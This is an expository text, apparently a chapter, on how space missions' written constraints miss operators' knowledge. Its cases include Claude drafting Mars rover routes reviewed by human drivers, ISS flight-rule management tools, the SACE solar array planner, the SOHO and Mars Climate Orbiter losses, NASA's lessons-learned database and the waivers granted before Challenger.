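Human drivers reviewed the routes and made small changes. The rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images had, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely. Anthropic says that Claude had not seen the rover's pictures. JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. These accounts are consistent only if JPL means the first draft and the orbital data. In this case, at least, Claude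 lacked information about one place on Mars rather than a rule about driving, and the drivers supplied that information because they routinely looked at ground-level images.

Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would miss something that an experienced driver would notice, and both accounts of them come from organisations with an interest in the result. JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, and Anthropic expects operators to spend less time in training. Today's drivers review routes using judgement they developed by laying out hundreds of metres at a time themselves. If their successors mostly approve routes drawn by software, they may be less able to recognise a bad one.

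## The International Space Station: what the written rules leave out

The International Space Station is a good test of whether writing more rules can close the gap between a domain model and what operators know. Crews have lived there since November 2000, and its flight controllers in Houston work from a very large body of approved documents. Barreiro and colleagues report that in a typical six months the controllers managed about 1,000 generic flight rules, which apply to every mission, and 100 more for particular flights. The controllers also managed 300 planning ground rules and 100 crew-scheduling constraints, which the mission planners use to lay out each day's activities.

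These 1,500 constraints don't include the limits in flight procedures, handbooks and briefing documents. Their number also creates a difficulty, because they form more than 1.1 million pairs. Most pairs contain unrelated constraints, but somebody has to know which pairs contain related ones.

### From a hazard report to a planning tool

Barreiro and colleagues reproduce two rules about the Station's amateur radios, which the crew use to talk to schools and hobbyists on the ground. One, a flight rule, cites a February 2005 hazard report about radio waves irradiating the Station's Russian segment. Because of that hazard, the crew had to switch off a radio called Sputnik-SM during spacewalks.

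Flight rule B15-24 extended this to all the amateur radios and included a further reason, that the radios could interfere with the spacesuits' own links. Engineers had calculated that transmissions could degrade the voice link to the Russian suits by up to 47.2 decibels, a factor of about 50,000 in power. For the American suits the figure was 23.8 decibels, a factor of about 240. The mission planners then wrote their own ground rule, 3.9.3, which schedules five minutes for the crew to turn the radios off.

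| Document | Equipment | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard report | Sputnik-SM | Off during spacewalks | Irradiation of the Russian segment |
| Flight rule B15-24 | All amateur radios | Off during spacewalks | The same hazard, and interference with the spacesuits' links |
| Planning rule 3.9.3 | An Ericsson set and a Kenwood D-700 | Switched off before spacewalks and "Russian vehicle events" | Possible frequency interference |

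The most serious change is that a required state becomes a required activity. The flight rule requires the radios to be off while astronauts are outside, but the planning rule only requires someone to turn them off beforehand. Suppose a planner schedules the power-down at 08:00, a radio contact with a school at 10:00 and a spacewalk at noon. This plan satisfies the planning rule as written, because the power-down comes before the spacewalk. But the radio will be on for the school contact, and it will still be on at noon unless the crew remember to turn it off again. A human planner would be unlikely to make this mistake, because she knows what the power-down is for.

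The planning rule also lists only two radio models, so it would not cover a third if the crew installed one, though the flight rule would. Interference is the only reason the planning rule gives. An engineer who moved the spacesuits to a different frequency might conclude that the radios could stay on, although the irradiation hazard would remain.

The planners also added vehicle events, which are not in flight rule B15-24. They cite the Station's safety engineers as another source, so they may well have had a good reason, but they don't record it.

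Finally, someone reads the planning rule and configures the planning software to flag plans that break it. In Barreiro and colleagues' example of this step, the radios turn off before "ISS commanding events", which matches neither printed rule. They were probably paraphrasing loosely, but a controller who did the same when configuring the software would change which plans it flagged.

### Lost reasons and overlapping rules

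Controllers wrote these constraints in Microsoft Word and circulated them by email. Safety staff, engineers, programme managers and international partners had to review them, and somebody merged the versions by hand. The approved text generally left out the full reasons for a rule and how it related to other documents. The radio rule is better documented than most because it includes the decibel figures, but the planners left out most of the reasoning when they wrote their version.

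Losing the reason for a rule becomes a problem when the Station changes. Equipment wears out, new modules arrive, and the team often turns a rule written for one flight into a generic rule for all flights. Someone then has to decide whether the old limit still applies, without knowing why it was set.

Overlapping rules cause trouble even when each group has good reasons for its own. Different parts of the flight control team kept much the same rules, and changing one did not automatically update the others. Barreiro and colleagues report that people often caught the resulting inconsistencies late, but not how many there were or whether any caused harm.

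Controllers may also have to enter the same constraint into several programs. Planning tools generate activities, analysis tools calculate quantities such as available power, and monitoring tools warn controllers when telemetry approaches a limit. Controllers configured all of these by hand, and had to reconfigure them when a draft rule changed before approval. A modeller who later compared two of the tools might find different limits and be unable to tell which was out of date.

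### Links, history and export

Barreiro and colleagues designed the Constraint and Flight Rule Management system, ConFRM, to deal with these problems. Whoever wrote a constraint would link it to the hazard reports, telemetry descriptions and other rules it depended on. If someone edited the radio flight rule, ConFRM would list the planning rule as one that might also need changing. It would save a new version whenever a rule moved from draft to review or approval, and keep each version's discussion with it. It could then export the approved constraints to documents, monitoring displays and planning software, so nobody had to retype them.

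If ConFRM had existed when the planners wrote rule 3.9.3, a link from that rule to the flight rule would have made the difference between them easier to find. But a person would still have had to notice that switching the radios off before a spacewalk is not the same as keeping them off during it. ConFRM could analyze the meaning of rules only if an author had expressed them formally, as numerical limits or models of activities. The designers expected it to detect contradictions and gaps in those rules. For example, if one rule applied below 10 degrees and another above 20, ConFRM could show that no rule covered the range between.

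That is one of the few ways software can find an omission before a person suspects it, but it works only where the written rules already define the range. It could not reveal that a pump also needs a rest between runs if no rule mentions rest. ConFRM would also report any limit marked "to be determined", but an author has already noticed those gaps. Export prevents copying errors, but it carries any omission in the original into every tool.

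The discussion threads might have captured more unwritten knowledge than the rules. A controller who would never propose a new flight rule might well comment that a certain valve sticks after a cold night. But the comments were stored with the constraint, not as part of it, so a planner would have had no access to the remark unless somebody turned it into a constraint.

When Barreiro and colleagues described ConFRM, they had prototyped each feature but not yet combined them, and they expected to deliver a preliminary version in September 2010. It is unclear whether flight controllers ever adopted it.

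### Asking flight controllers with prompts

While ConFRM gave controllers a better place to write what they knew, Bonasso and Boddy (2010), in *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts*, tried to help them think of what to write. They worked with procedures for spacewalks and for the Station's power system. A procedure lists the steps of a task, but an automated planner also needs information about what must be true before the task starts and what the task changes. The controllers who wrote the procedures had this information, but most of them knew little or nothing about automated planning.

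The design added a series of questions to PRIDE, the program in which controllers wrote procedures. The main example is a short procedure for removing a light from the outside of the Station. An astronaut unbolts the light with a power grip tool and puts it in a bag. The controller first selects the purpose of the procedure from a list and picks the grip tool from a catalogue.

An obvious next question would be what conditions must hold for the procedure to apply. Bonasso and Boddy avoided it because it was too open-ended, and used prompts about location, possession and containment instead:

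| PRIDE's prompt, in substance | The controller's answer | What the model gains |
|---|---|---|
| Should the astronaut possess anything? | The bag and the grip tool | The astronaut must have both at the start |
| Must anything be in the same place? | The astronaut and the light | Both must be at the same location at the start |
| Will the bag contain anything afterwards? | The light | The light ends up in the bag |
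| How many minutes will it take? | 12 | The duration of the activity |

The controller also restricts the object to this type of light, instead of any piece of Station equipment, so that the planner will not use the procedure to unbolt something else.

An expert might not mention in an interview something as obvious as the astronaut needing to be where the work is, but a planner without that condition could schedule the work while the astronaut was at the other end of the Station.

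The planner can build the whole task from several such descriptions. The astronaut picks up a bag, travels along the handrails to the light and puts the light in the bag. The controller describes most of these steps as goals, so the planner can leave out the first step if the astronaut already has a bag, or move the robotic arm to the light if he is standing on it. The plans that Bonasso and Boddy print never include fetching the grip tool, so they work only if the astronaut has one from the start. Because the controller answered the question about possession, a planner can detect when he doesn't have one.

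Now suppose the light must be switched off before anyone unbolts it. None of the prompts is about electrical power. The controller might mention this requirement in the description that PRIDE requests at the end, but PRIDE would store that text as a comment, which the planner ignores. Similarly, in the printed example for picking up an item, the comment describes the astronaut untethering the item and attaching it to the suit, but the formal conditions and effects cover only location and possession. A planner using this entry could not check a rule about tethers.

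The power condition would also be easy to miss because it involves two groups. The spacewalk controllers write the procedure, and the power controllers know how to make the equipment safe. *Peer-to-peer planning for space mission control*, by Barreiro, Jones and Schaffer, describes a prototype that supported crew planning and power planning separately, since each depends on intimate knowledge of its own area. If each group answered only the prompts about its own procedures, both might assume that the other had recorded the condition.

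Other kinds of constraint would need their own prompts. *ConCEPT*, a paper on an editor that checks Station procedures against constraints, lists oxygen, fuel, required warnings and actions that must be done first. The early design also left out timing, requiring every condition to hold only when the activity began. A controller could not have specified that the light had to stay off for the full 12 minutes, or cool for ten minutes first.

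Adding prompts would help, but somebody has to realise that a new category is needed and define its terms. Bonasso and Boddy had already spent a year preparing the formal procedures and the vocabulary for their examples. They expected the fixed questions to quickly become too restrictive as the models grew, and planned to let users edit the descriptions directly, with further checks against mistakes. Putting the open question back at the end would also be worthwhile, because by then the controller has dealt with the obvious conditions and may have an unusual one in mind.

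Bonasso and Boddy planned to test the finished models by running a planner on a range of situations and diagnosing the cases in which it found no plan. This would expose conditions that were too strict. It would also expose some missing effects, because the planner cannot reach a goal if no activity appears to achieve it. The test would not expose a missing precondition, because the planner could still find a plan without it. The researchers were still coding the design and report no trial with controllers, so they could not say how many conditions the prompts would elicit in practice.

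### Planning the solar arrays

The controllers responsible for the Station's power already had detailed written rules for its eight solar arrays. Each array turns on its own joint, and the four arrays on each side also share a larger rotary joint. The arrays produce the most power when they follow the sun, but following it is not always safe. Thruster firings put loads on the joints, and exhaust and dumped water can contaminate the arrays' surfaces. Uneven shadow can make the long struts that keep an array taut expand by different amounts, which could destroy the array.

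Controllers needed about four weeks to plan four weeks of solar array operations by hand. NASA's Ames Research Center built the Solar Array Constraint Engine (SACE) to automate this work, using EUROPA, the software that enforced constraints in MAPGEN. *Planning and Monitoring Solar Array Operations on the ISS* (Reddy, Ai-Chang and colleagues) describes SACE's development, and *ICKEPS 2012 Challenge Domain* (Frank, 2012) sets out the planning problem for a competition among modellers.

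Much of the written knowledge was in coloured tables. For a given situation, a table marked each of the 129,600 combinations of an array's two joint angles as green, yellow or red. Red normally meant a combination was forbidden, but controllers could accept red for contamination. Their certified procedure was to avoid red for power first, then red for structural loads, red for shadow, yellow for loads, and only then red for contamination. The procedure therefore favours a position with green loads and red contamination over an otherwise equal one with yellow loads and no contamination, even though a modeller who had only the colour key would have forbidden the first position.

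Other knowledge was implicit in how the procedures worked. Each joint could follow the sun, hold its angle with a motor, or hold it with a physical barrier. Controllers chose among these by following about 40 lines of if-then instructions, in which later lines could overwrite the results of earlier ones. The outcome therefore depended on the order of the lines, whereas EUROPA needed constraints that held regardless of order. Reddy and colleagues describe translating the instructions into such constraints as one of their tougher challenges.

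Frank's specification replaces the instructions with two tables. Two rows of one table describe the same situation, but one lists the motor for holding the array's own joint and the other lists the barrier. A general rule resolves such conflicts by taking the more restrictive choice, which here is the barrier. A modeller could apply that rule correctly without learning whether the duplicate row was intended.

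### What the controllers added

Reddy and colleagues attribute SACE's success mainly to close work with the controllers. The developers spoke with them by telephone twice a week and occasionally visited Mission Control to watch them work. Over two years, the rules in the model changed considerably, and some constraints that the developers had thought were simple tables turned out to need complex calculations.

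Shadow on the struts was probably one of these. The danger depends on how long each strut has been in shadow, so a position that is safe after an hour of even sunlight might be dangerous after an hour of uneven shade. SACE could calculate this reliably only once it had the whole sequence of events, so it checked the finished plan. Frank's later specification treats shadow as another coloured table. That may have been a sensible simplification for a competition, but a modeller who had only the table would not know that earlier shadow mattered.

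The controllers' habits also shaped SACE's search. It chose the best position for each situation in turn, and if the arrays had too little time to move between two situations, it looked for one position that suited both. This method could miss the best overall plan and occasionally fail to find any workable plan. The developers accepted that because the controllers already worked similarly and would trust the results more easily. A modeller reading the flight rules would have had no reason to include this habit, which is not a constraint.

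Some constraints were new to everyone. After metal shavings turned up in one of the large rotary joints, for example, controllers had to turn it as little as possible. SACE's developers found this workaround fairly easy to add, partly because the software already let users restrict the angles and modes of individual joints. Users could also switch individual constraints on and off, a feature MAPGEN's developers had wanted to offer. As with MAPGEN's daily constraints, a manual restriction protected the joint only if someone remembered to enter it.

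Another problem came from treating the arrays as independent. To save time, SACE had chosen each array's angle separately for any given position of the shared joint. But when the sun is far from the plane of the Station's orbit, the outer arrays shade the inner ones, reducing their power and affecting the strain on their struts. An angle that looked safe for one array could therefore endanger its neighbour. Reddy and colleagues do not make clear whether the developers had overlooked the shadowing or had left it out until the Station's construction made it important.

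Correcting it required SACE to consider neighbouring arrays together. For the four arrays on one side, treating them as two pairs instead of separately increased the number of angle combinations 180-fold, from 4 × 360² (about 518,000) to 2 × 360³ (about 93 million). SACE could rule out many of these in advance, but planning time still rose from about half an hour to several hours. A team under pressure to produce plans quickly would have had a reason to leave the interaction out.

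Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Frank separates the constraints that controllers supplied in conversation from those that the developers found in documents. The calls and visits clearly changed the model, but these accounts don't show how many unwritten constraints they revealed, or whether violating any of them would have damaged an array. The planner also hadn't been tested in service. Frank (2013), in *Planning Solar Array Operations on the International Space Station*, reports that controllers were using SACE to monitor the arrays while its planning function was still being certified. By then it could produce in tens of minutes a plan that had taken people weeks.

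*ISS Solar Array Management* describes another set of NASA programs for the same arrays, with separate components for timing the shadows and for working out which joints to lock. If controllers used both systems, anyone who learned something new about a joint would have had to make sure both included it.

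## SOHO and Mars Climate Orbiter: warnings and knowledge that stayed with individuals

In June 1998 the solar observatory SOHO lost control of its attitude after executing a set of commands, and in September 1999 Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low over Mars. People had written the commands and calculated the orbiter's course without an automated planner. Both losses are still informative about domain models because investigators later asked who had known what. An engineer had stated the rule that would have kept SOHO safe, and navigators had doubted the orbiter's course for months, but little of this had reached the procedures, manuals and anomaly reports that a modeller would work from.

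### A rule about one gyroscope

SOHO launched in December 1995 as a joint mission of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA). A contractor's operations team ran it from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with support from ESA staff and an engineer at Matra Marconi Space, which had led its construction. The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) found nothing wrong with the spacecraft and traced the loss to errors on the ground.

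SOHO had three gyroscopes that measured how fast it rolled about the axis pointing at the sun. Gyro A guided the safe mode, a simple protective mode that used thrusters to keep SOHO facing the sun. Gyro B fed a monitor that triggered the safe mode if the spacecraft rolled too fast. Gyro C supplied roll rates to the attitude computer when the computer was using the thrusters.

Gyroscopes wear out, so operators stopped them when they weren't needed. SOHO had a software function that restarted Gyro A whenever the spacecraft entered safe mode. Anyone who stopped Gyro A had to enable this function, because otherwise safe mode would depend on a gyroscope that always read zero.

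At first, operators could obey this rule without knowing it, as long as they used two stored procedures as instructed in the user's manual. IRU-WAKE started the gyroscopes and disabled the restart function, and IRU-REST stopped the gyroscopes and re-enabled the function.

In late 1996 the team became concerned that the gyroscopes were running for longer than expected. Another European satellite had had gyroscope trouble, and ESA and NASA were discussing an extension of SOHO's mission. The team decided to calibrate the gyroscopes less often and to stop them between each calibration and the manoeuvre that followed, so the operators edited several procedures. While they were discussing the changes to IRU-WAKE and IRU-REST, the Matra Marconi engineer told them by e-mail that the restart function must be enabled every time Gyro A is stopped.

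The operators also edited a third procedure, A_CONFIG_N, which until then had only reconfigured the gyroscopes after a calibration. They gave it an option to stop Gyro A but left out the command that enables the restart function. The board attributes the omission to the editor's lack of knowledge of the system. The change request was an internal document, and nobody at NASA, ESA or Matra Marconi knew that A_CONFIG_N had changed.

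The engineer therefore knew the rule but didn't know about the procedure that broke it. Somebody on the operations team presumably read the e-mail, but the board doesn't say who, or whether that person saw the edited procedure.

### The night of 24 June 1998

The error did no harm for nearly 16 months, because the calibrations of April and September 1997 did not use the new option. In June 1998, a scheduling problem with NASA's ground antennas led the team to put a calibration and a reaction wheel manoeuvre back to back on the same day. This left no reason to stop a gyroscope between them, but the day's script still used A_CONFIG_N to stop Gyro A.

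A second faulty procedure left Gyro B in a sensitive setting that made the roll rate appear 20 times too high.

| Time (UTC) | Command or event | Actual state of the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier on 24 June | A_CONFIG_N stops Gyro A after the calibration | The restart function is still off |
| 23:08 | Operators switch on the roll monitor | Gyro B exaggerates the roll |
| 23:16 | The monitor triggers the safe mode | The safe mode depends on Gyro A, which is not spinning |
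| 01:52 | Operators correct Gyro B's setting | Gyro B is now accurate, and Gyro A is still stopped |
| 02:20 | The attitude computer takes over, using Gyro A | The computer calculates a roll that does not exist |
| 02:34 | Thrusters fire to correct it | SOHO begins to roll |
| 02:35 | The monitor triggers the safe mode again | Gyro B has correctly measured the roll |
| 03:53 | Operators switch Gyro B off | SOHO has lost its protection against fast rolls |
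| 04:20 | The attitude computer takes over again | It still relies on Gyro A |
| 04:35 | Thrusters fire again | The roll gets faster |
| 04:38 | SOHO points too far from the sun and enters the safe mode a third time | The safe mode can no longer control it |
| 04:43 | Controllers lose the signal | |

The false roll came from a routine correction. Every gyroscope shows a slight rotation even when the spacecraft is still, and the computer subtracts this known drift from the reading. Gyro A had stopped and read zero, so subtracting its drift of about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second left a small constant rotation. From 02:20 to the first thruster firing at 02:34, this would have added up to about 0.14 degrees. The thrusters then made SOHO roll, but Gyro A could not register the movement, so the calculated error did not shrink and the firing continued. Within a minute the roll was fast enough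 to trip the monitor.

The operators now had one gyroscope reading zero and another showing a varying roll, and the mission manager and the Matra Marconi engineer decided that Gyro B was faulty. The board does not say whether this engineer was the one who had sent the e-mail. Knowing the rule might even have been misleading, because anyone who assumed that the procedures followed it would have expected Gyro A to have restarted.

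The team also had written instructions that would have revealed the problem if followed. According to the operations script, Gyro A should have been spinning on entry to the safe mode, and operators should have examined the last three sets of measurements stored before the fault. Nobody did either check. The team had moved back to the old control room that evening, and it could not easily display those measurements, a defect reported in 1994. The board concluded that checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss.

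SOHO's designers intended safe mode to give operators at least 48 hours to work out what was wrong. The team began its first recovery about two hours after the first safe mode and its second about 45 minutes after the next. A similar shortcut in March 1998 had caused another safe mode but no lasting damage, and the board thought this had made the team overconfident.

SOHO survived, and when the board published its findings, ESA's *Recovery of SOHO spacecraft continues successfully* (1998) reported that work to return the spacecraft to normal operation was going well.

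### What SOHO's reviews missed

Reviewers received the planned operations as a list of procedure names. A_CONFIG_N could now stop a gyroscope, but its name had not changed, so reviewers could not tell this from the list. The change was visible in the procedure's commands, but the two people from ESA and Matra Marconi who knew the spacecraft best did not know the language the operators used to write procedures.

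The operations team had tested its modified procedures on a NASA simulator that lacked some of the changes to SOHO's onboard software. The team also considered each change separately. An option to stop Gyro A looks harmless unless someone considers how the safe mode would work afterwards. Ground software had triggered two earlier safe modes, and the team had postponed a recommended review of all its software and procedures because other tasks took priority.

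A comparison like the one EO-1's modellers made would probably have exposed the missing command. IRU-REST and the edited A_CONFIG_N could both stop Gyro A, but only IRU-REST then enabled the restart function. To compare them, however, someone would first have had to realise that two procedures with such different names did the same job.

### Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 as the spacecraft fired its engine to enter orbit. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) names a unit error as the root cause. A ground program reported the impulse (force multiplied by duration) of small thruster firings in pound-seconds. JPL's navigation software treated the values as newton-seconds, so it underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

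The constraint in this case was written down. The specification for exchanging the data required metric units, but the people who wrote the program did not follow it. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end, which could have exposed the mistake.

The spacecraft took nine months to reach Mars, so there was time to find the error. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, emphasised "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". That inability is closer to what happened on SOHO than the error itself is, because several people had noticed that something was wrong.

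### Doubts that travelled by e-mail

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the program's files because of formatting faults. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which operated the spacecraft, told them by e-mail when the thrusters were about to fire, and the navigators estimated the effects themselves. They began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week it was apparent that the files understated the thrusters' effect on the course.

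The size of the error was hard to measure. Navigators track a distant spacecraft partly by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows motion towards or away from the Earth, but these thrusters pushed mostly sideways to that line. As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators calculated its course in three ways. The calculation that used only Doppler data consistently put it closer to the planet than the others did, and the navigators never resolved the difference.

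The project had a formal process for reporting such problems, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report. The navigators used e-mail instead, and the board found that some team members did not understand the purpose of the formal reports. A formal report would have put the discrepancy into the project's problem-tracking system, where people outside the navigation team could have found it. It might still have gone unanswered, because the operations project had no mission assurance manager to follow up on such reports.

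Information also failed to reach the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as they had expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's single solar array. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft daily, but dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The navigators also didn't learn until long after launch that the orbiter itself calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. NASA's board thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error.

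The last course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a first closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival the estimate was as low as 110. The team considered 80 kilometres the lowest survivable altitude. Shortly before arrival, somebody asked for another correction to raise the orbit. The team discussed this only verbally, and nobody had finished the analysis, tests or procedures needed to carry it out. After the loss, the final calculation with the correct units put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

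On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancy, and two days later the team found the unit error. Both groups had held the relevant data since April, although an earlier conversation might not have produced an answer so quickly, because by late September everyone was looking for a cause.

If an automated planner had had to approve the arrival, using a domain model that required a closest approach of at least 80 kilometres, it would have accepted an estimate of 110 kilometres. The constraint would have been correct, but the estimate was wrong, and the reasons for distrusting it were in the navigators' e-mails. The model would have needed another rule, perhaps one requiring a larger margin whenever different methods of calculating the course disagreed. A modeller could have written that rule only after learning about the disagreement.

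### The lessons-learned database

The usual remedy after an accident is to record the lesson where later projects can find it. NASA has done this since the 1990s in its Lessons Learned Information System, an online database open to the whole agency. NASA's *Lessons Learned* entry on Mars Climate Orbiter (1999) is dated 1 December 1999, three weeks after the board's report. NASA's *Lessons Learned* entry on SOHO (1999) has the same date, 15 months after the SOHO board's report.

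The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, and of Mars Polar Lander ten weeks later, led Congress to ask whether NASA was learning from its failures. In the summer of 2001, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) sent an online questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 115 of them (60 per cent) completed it. The GAO described the survey in *NASA: Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002).

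NASA's rules required these managers to consult the database before major milestones and to submit significant lessons promptly. Only 23 per cent had submitted a lesson in the previous two years, while 43 per cent had not, and another 27 per cent did not know the database existed. About 90 per cent said they knew their own programme's lessons very well, but none said that about lessons from other NASA centres. They learned mainly from reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues, much as SOHO's operators had learned about Gyro A.

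The database then held more than 900 lessons, and one official said reading them had taken about two weeks. Nobody checked whether accepted lessons were still current. Some managers were also reluctant to submit failures for fear of looking bad. GAO recommended making the database easier to search, offering incentives for sharing, and using mentoring and storytelling more.

Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that the database had not become much more popular. The auditors contacted all 32 science and space flight projects that NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and managers of 28 replied. Sixteen had used the database and only six called it useful. Twelve had contributed to it. One manager said his project had found nothing useful but could say it had "checked this box".

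The database cost $782,000 in the 2011 financial year, and each centre's funding had little to do with how much it contributed. From 2008 to 2010 JPL received $70,000 and submitted 35 lessons, while Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and submitted five. The comparison is a little unfair to Glenn, because part of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the agency. The rules had also weakened. Until 2007 managers had to record lessons throughout a project, but after that only at the end, when many people who remembered the early problems might have left.

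Six of NASA's ten centres did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards, which is the most relevant figure for planning models. A modeller at one of those centres could read every relevant standard and still miss a lesson that should have changed one of them. NASA's chief engineer agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer and produce a strategy by March 2013, but still said the database was worth its cost.

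The two surveys used different questions, so their percentages don't show whether use rose or fell. Both questioned managers, and neither asked operators or modellers whether a recorded lesson had ever changed a command or a constraint. GAO gives one example of a lesson that failed to change a design. After losing Mars Observer, a spacecraft launched in 1992, NASA had learned the importance of receiving telemetry during critical events, but Mars Polar Lander's design prevented it from transmitting during descent.

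The European Space Operations Centre, ESA's mission control centre in Germany, has tried to capture its staff's knowledge of flying spacecraft more systematically, as Mugellesi Dow and Pallaschke described in 2010. SOHO needed more than a written record. The Matra Marconi engineer had already put the rule in writing, but it also had to reach whoever next edited a procedure that could stop Gyro A.

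NASA has also used the storytelling that GAO recommended. ASK Magazine's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) retells the loss of SOHO for project managers. It may well make them more careful about edited procedures, but an automated planner needs much more specific information.

### Turning a SOHO lesson into a constraint

A planner cannot use a recorded lesson until someone gives it a trigger, a limit and a scope. The trigger is the condition that brings the rule into force. The limit is what must then be true, and how soon. The scope defines which activities the rule covers and when it stops applying. Many of the NASA/ESA board's recommendations lack all three. For example, the board advised the agencies to reassess their staffing, which is sensible advice for managers, but planning software could not test a plan against it.

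The lesson about Gyro A can become a constraint, although the board's report does not supply every part:

| Part | Gyro A constraint | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Gyro A is not spinning | The board's description of the safe mode |
| Limit: required state | The restart function is enabled | The engineer's e-mail, as the board summarises it |
| Limit: time allowed | A few seconds, perhaps, between stopping the gyroscope and enabling the function | Not in the report; an engineer would have to set it |
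| Scope | Every procedure, for as long as the safe mode depends on Gyro A | Partly in the report; a modeller would have to add the end condition |

Apart from that short allowance, the constraint requires that Gyro A be spinning or the restart function be enabled at all times. During a calibration, IRU-WAKE has disabled the function but Gyro A is spinning, so the plan satisfies the constraint. After IRU-REST, Gyro A has stopped but the function is enabled, which also satisfies it. After the edited A_CONFIG_N, Gyro A has stopped and the function is disabled, which violates it. A planner or plan checker with this constraint would have rejected the June plan before the team sent any of its commands.

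A narrower version of the constraint could have missed the error. If a modeller had correctly recorded that IRU-REST must enable the restart function, but nothing more, the June plan would have passed because it did not use IRU-REST to stop Gyro A.

The constraint also works only if the model describes each procedure accurately. A description of A_CONFIG_N written before the February 1997 change would not have shown that the procedure could stop a gyroscope. The planner would have calculated that Gyro A was still spinning and accepted the plan. Someone would have had to tell the modeller about the change, and the operations team had told nobody outside the team.

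The background section of the board's report also mentions that all three gyroscopes should be running during a reaction wheel manoeuvre. This constraint is simpler to encode. As a precondition of the manoeuvre, it would have ruled out the June plan even if A_CONFIG_N had enabled the restart function, but again only if the model showed that Gyro A had stopped.

The constraint's scope needs an end condition because spacecraft change. SOHO's last working gyroscope failed in December 1998, and engineers then wrote software to fly the spacecraft without gyroscopes. When the lesson entered NASA's database a year later, Gyro A was permanently out of service. With the restart function off, a planner that still enforced the old constraint would have rejected every plan.

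## Space shuttle waivers: when the applied rule departs from the written one

A written constraint can mislead a planner even when the hardware hasn't changed, if managers keep granting exceptions to it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. NASA had waived a constraint on the booster rocket joints to launch six earlier flights. A planner that enforced the constraint literally would have rejected all six, while one modelled only on what NASA did would not have restricted launches because of the joints.

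### How a NASA waiver works

NASA grants two kinds of formal exception to its technical requirements, deviations and waivers. Its software handbook defines a deviation as releasing a project from a requirement before that requirement comes under formal change control. A waiver releases the project afterwards, when other people may already be relying on the requirement.

NASA's *Waiver FAQs* describes how projects requested exceptions to the agency's project-management rules around 2008. Staff filled in a standard form. Early in a project they could attach several requests to one waiver, but later they had to submit each request separately. The handbook recommends justifying a software waiver with a risk assessment from the centre's safety staff, obtained before anyone approves the waiver.

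Who must approve a waiver depends on who owns the requirement and what the waiver affects. NASA's *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021), which was due to expire in December 2025, sets out the rules for the Armstrong Flight Research Center in California. For one of the centre's own requirements, the signatories include the head of the responsible branch, the chief above that branch and the centre's chief engineer. If the waiver affects safety, the head of the relevant safety branch and the director of safety and mission assurance must also sign.

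The decision on whether to waive a requirement that a project set for itself may stay inside the project. Under NASA's procedure for the Ames Research Center, requests to waive such a requirement go to the project or programme, or to the authority directly responsible for it. Missions usually set their own flight rules, so people outside a mission may never hear about an exception to them.

In an example from NASA's *Waiver Process*, NASA requires a safety factor of 1.5 for a pressure tank, and the project decides to use 2.0. The project can later lower the factor to 1.5 on its own authority, but needs approval from an independent technical authority to use 1.4. A modeller who sees only the figure 2.0 in the project's documents cannot tell how far the project can lower it without that approval.

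Under NASA's software rules, project staff record any changes to the requirements that result from an approved waiver. A waiver for one specific case should end with that case. If the exception is permanent, it should lead to a new rule. Someone also has to make the same change in the planner's domain model and remove it when the waiver ends.

### The constraint on the booster joints

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed. Workers assembled each booster from segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), and two more sealed the joint at the nozzle. In each pair, the secondary ring backed up the primary, and a layer of putty protected both. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to reach the rings.

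In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had launched in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches to hot gas and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had sealed but had lost 0.032 inches. A review that February had predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion on the primary and 0.004 on the secondary.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, dated 10 July 1985 in Marshall's records. Under Marshall's 1980 guidelines, a problem this serious barred launch until engineers had established a fix or there was sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, questioned Mulloy about the constraint in May 1986.

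Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, from 51-F in July 1985 to 61-C in January 1986. He argued mainly that a higher-pressure leak test should prevent another case like 51-B. In the test, technicians pumped air between the two rings. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a leaking primary ring, but at 200 the air would blow through the putty and expose the leak. If a primary ring failed anyway, a mathematical model predicted that the secondary would erode by no more than 0.075 inches, and in tests a ring had still sealed after losing 0.125 inches.

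However, the stronger test left holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. The Commission found that nozzle rings showed erosion or leaking gas on 12 per cent of flights at the original test pressure of 50, on 56 per cent at 100, and on 88 per cent at 200. The test that justified the waivers therefore probably made erosion more common. The Commission reports no further erosion of a secondary ring on the six flights, but primary nozzle rings eroded on four of them.

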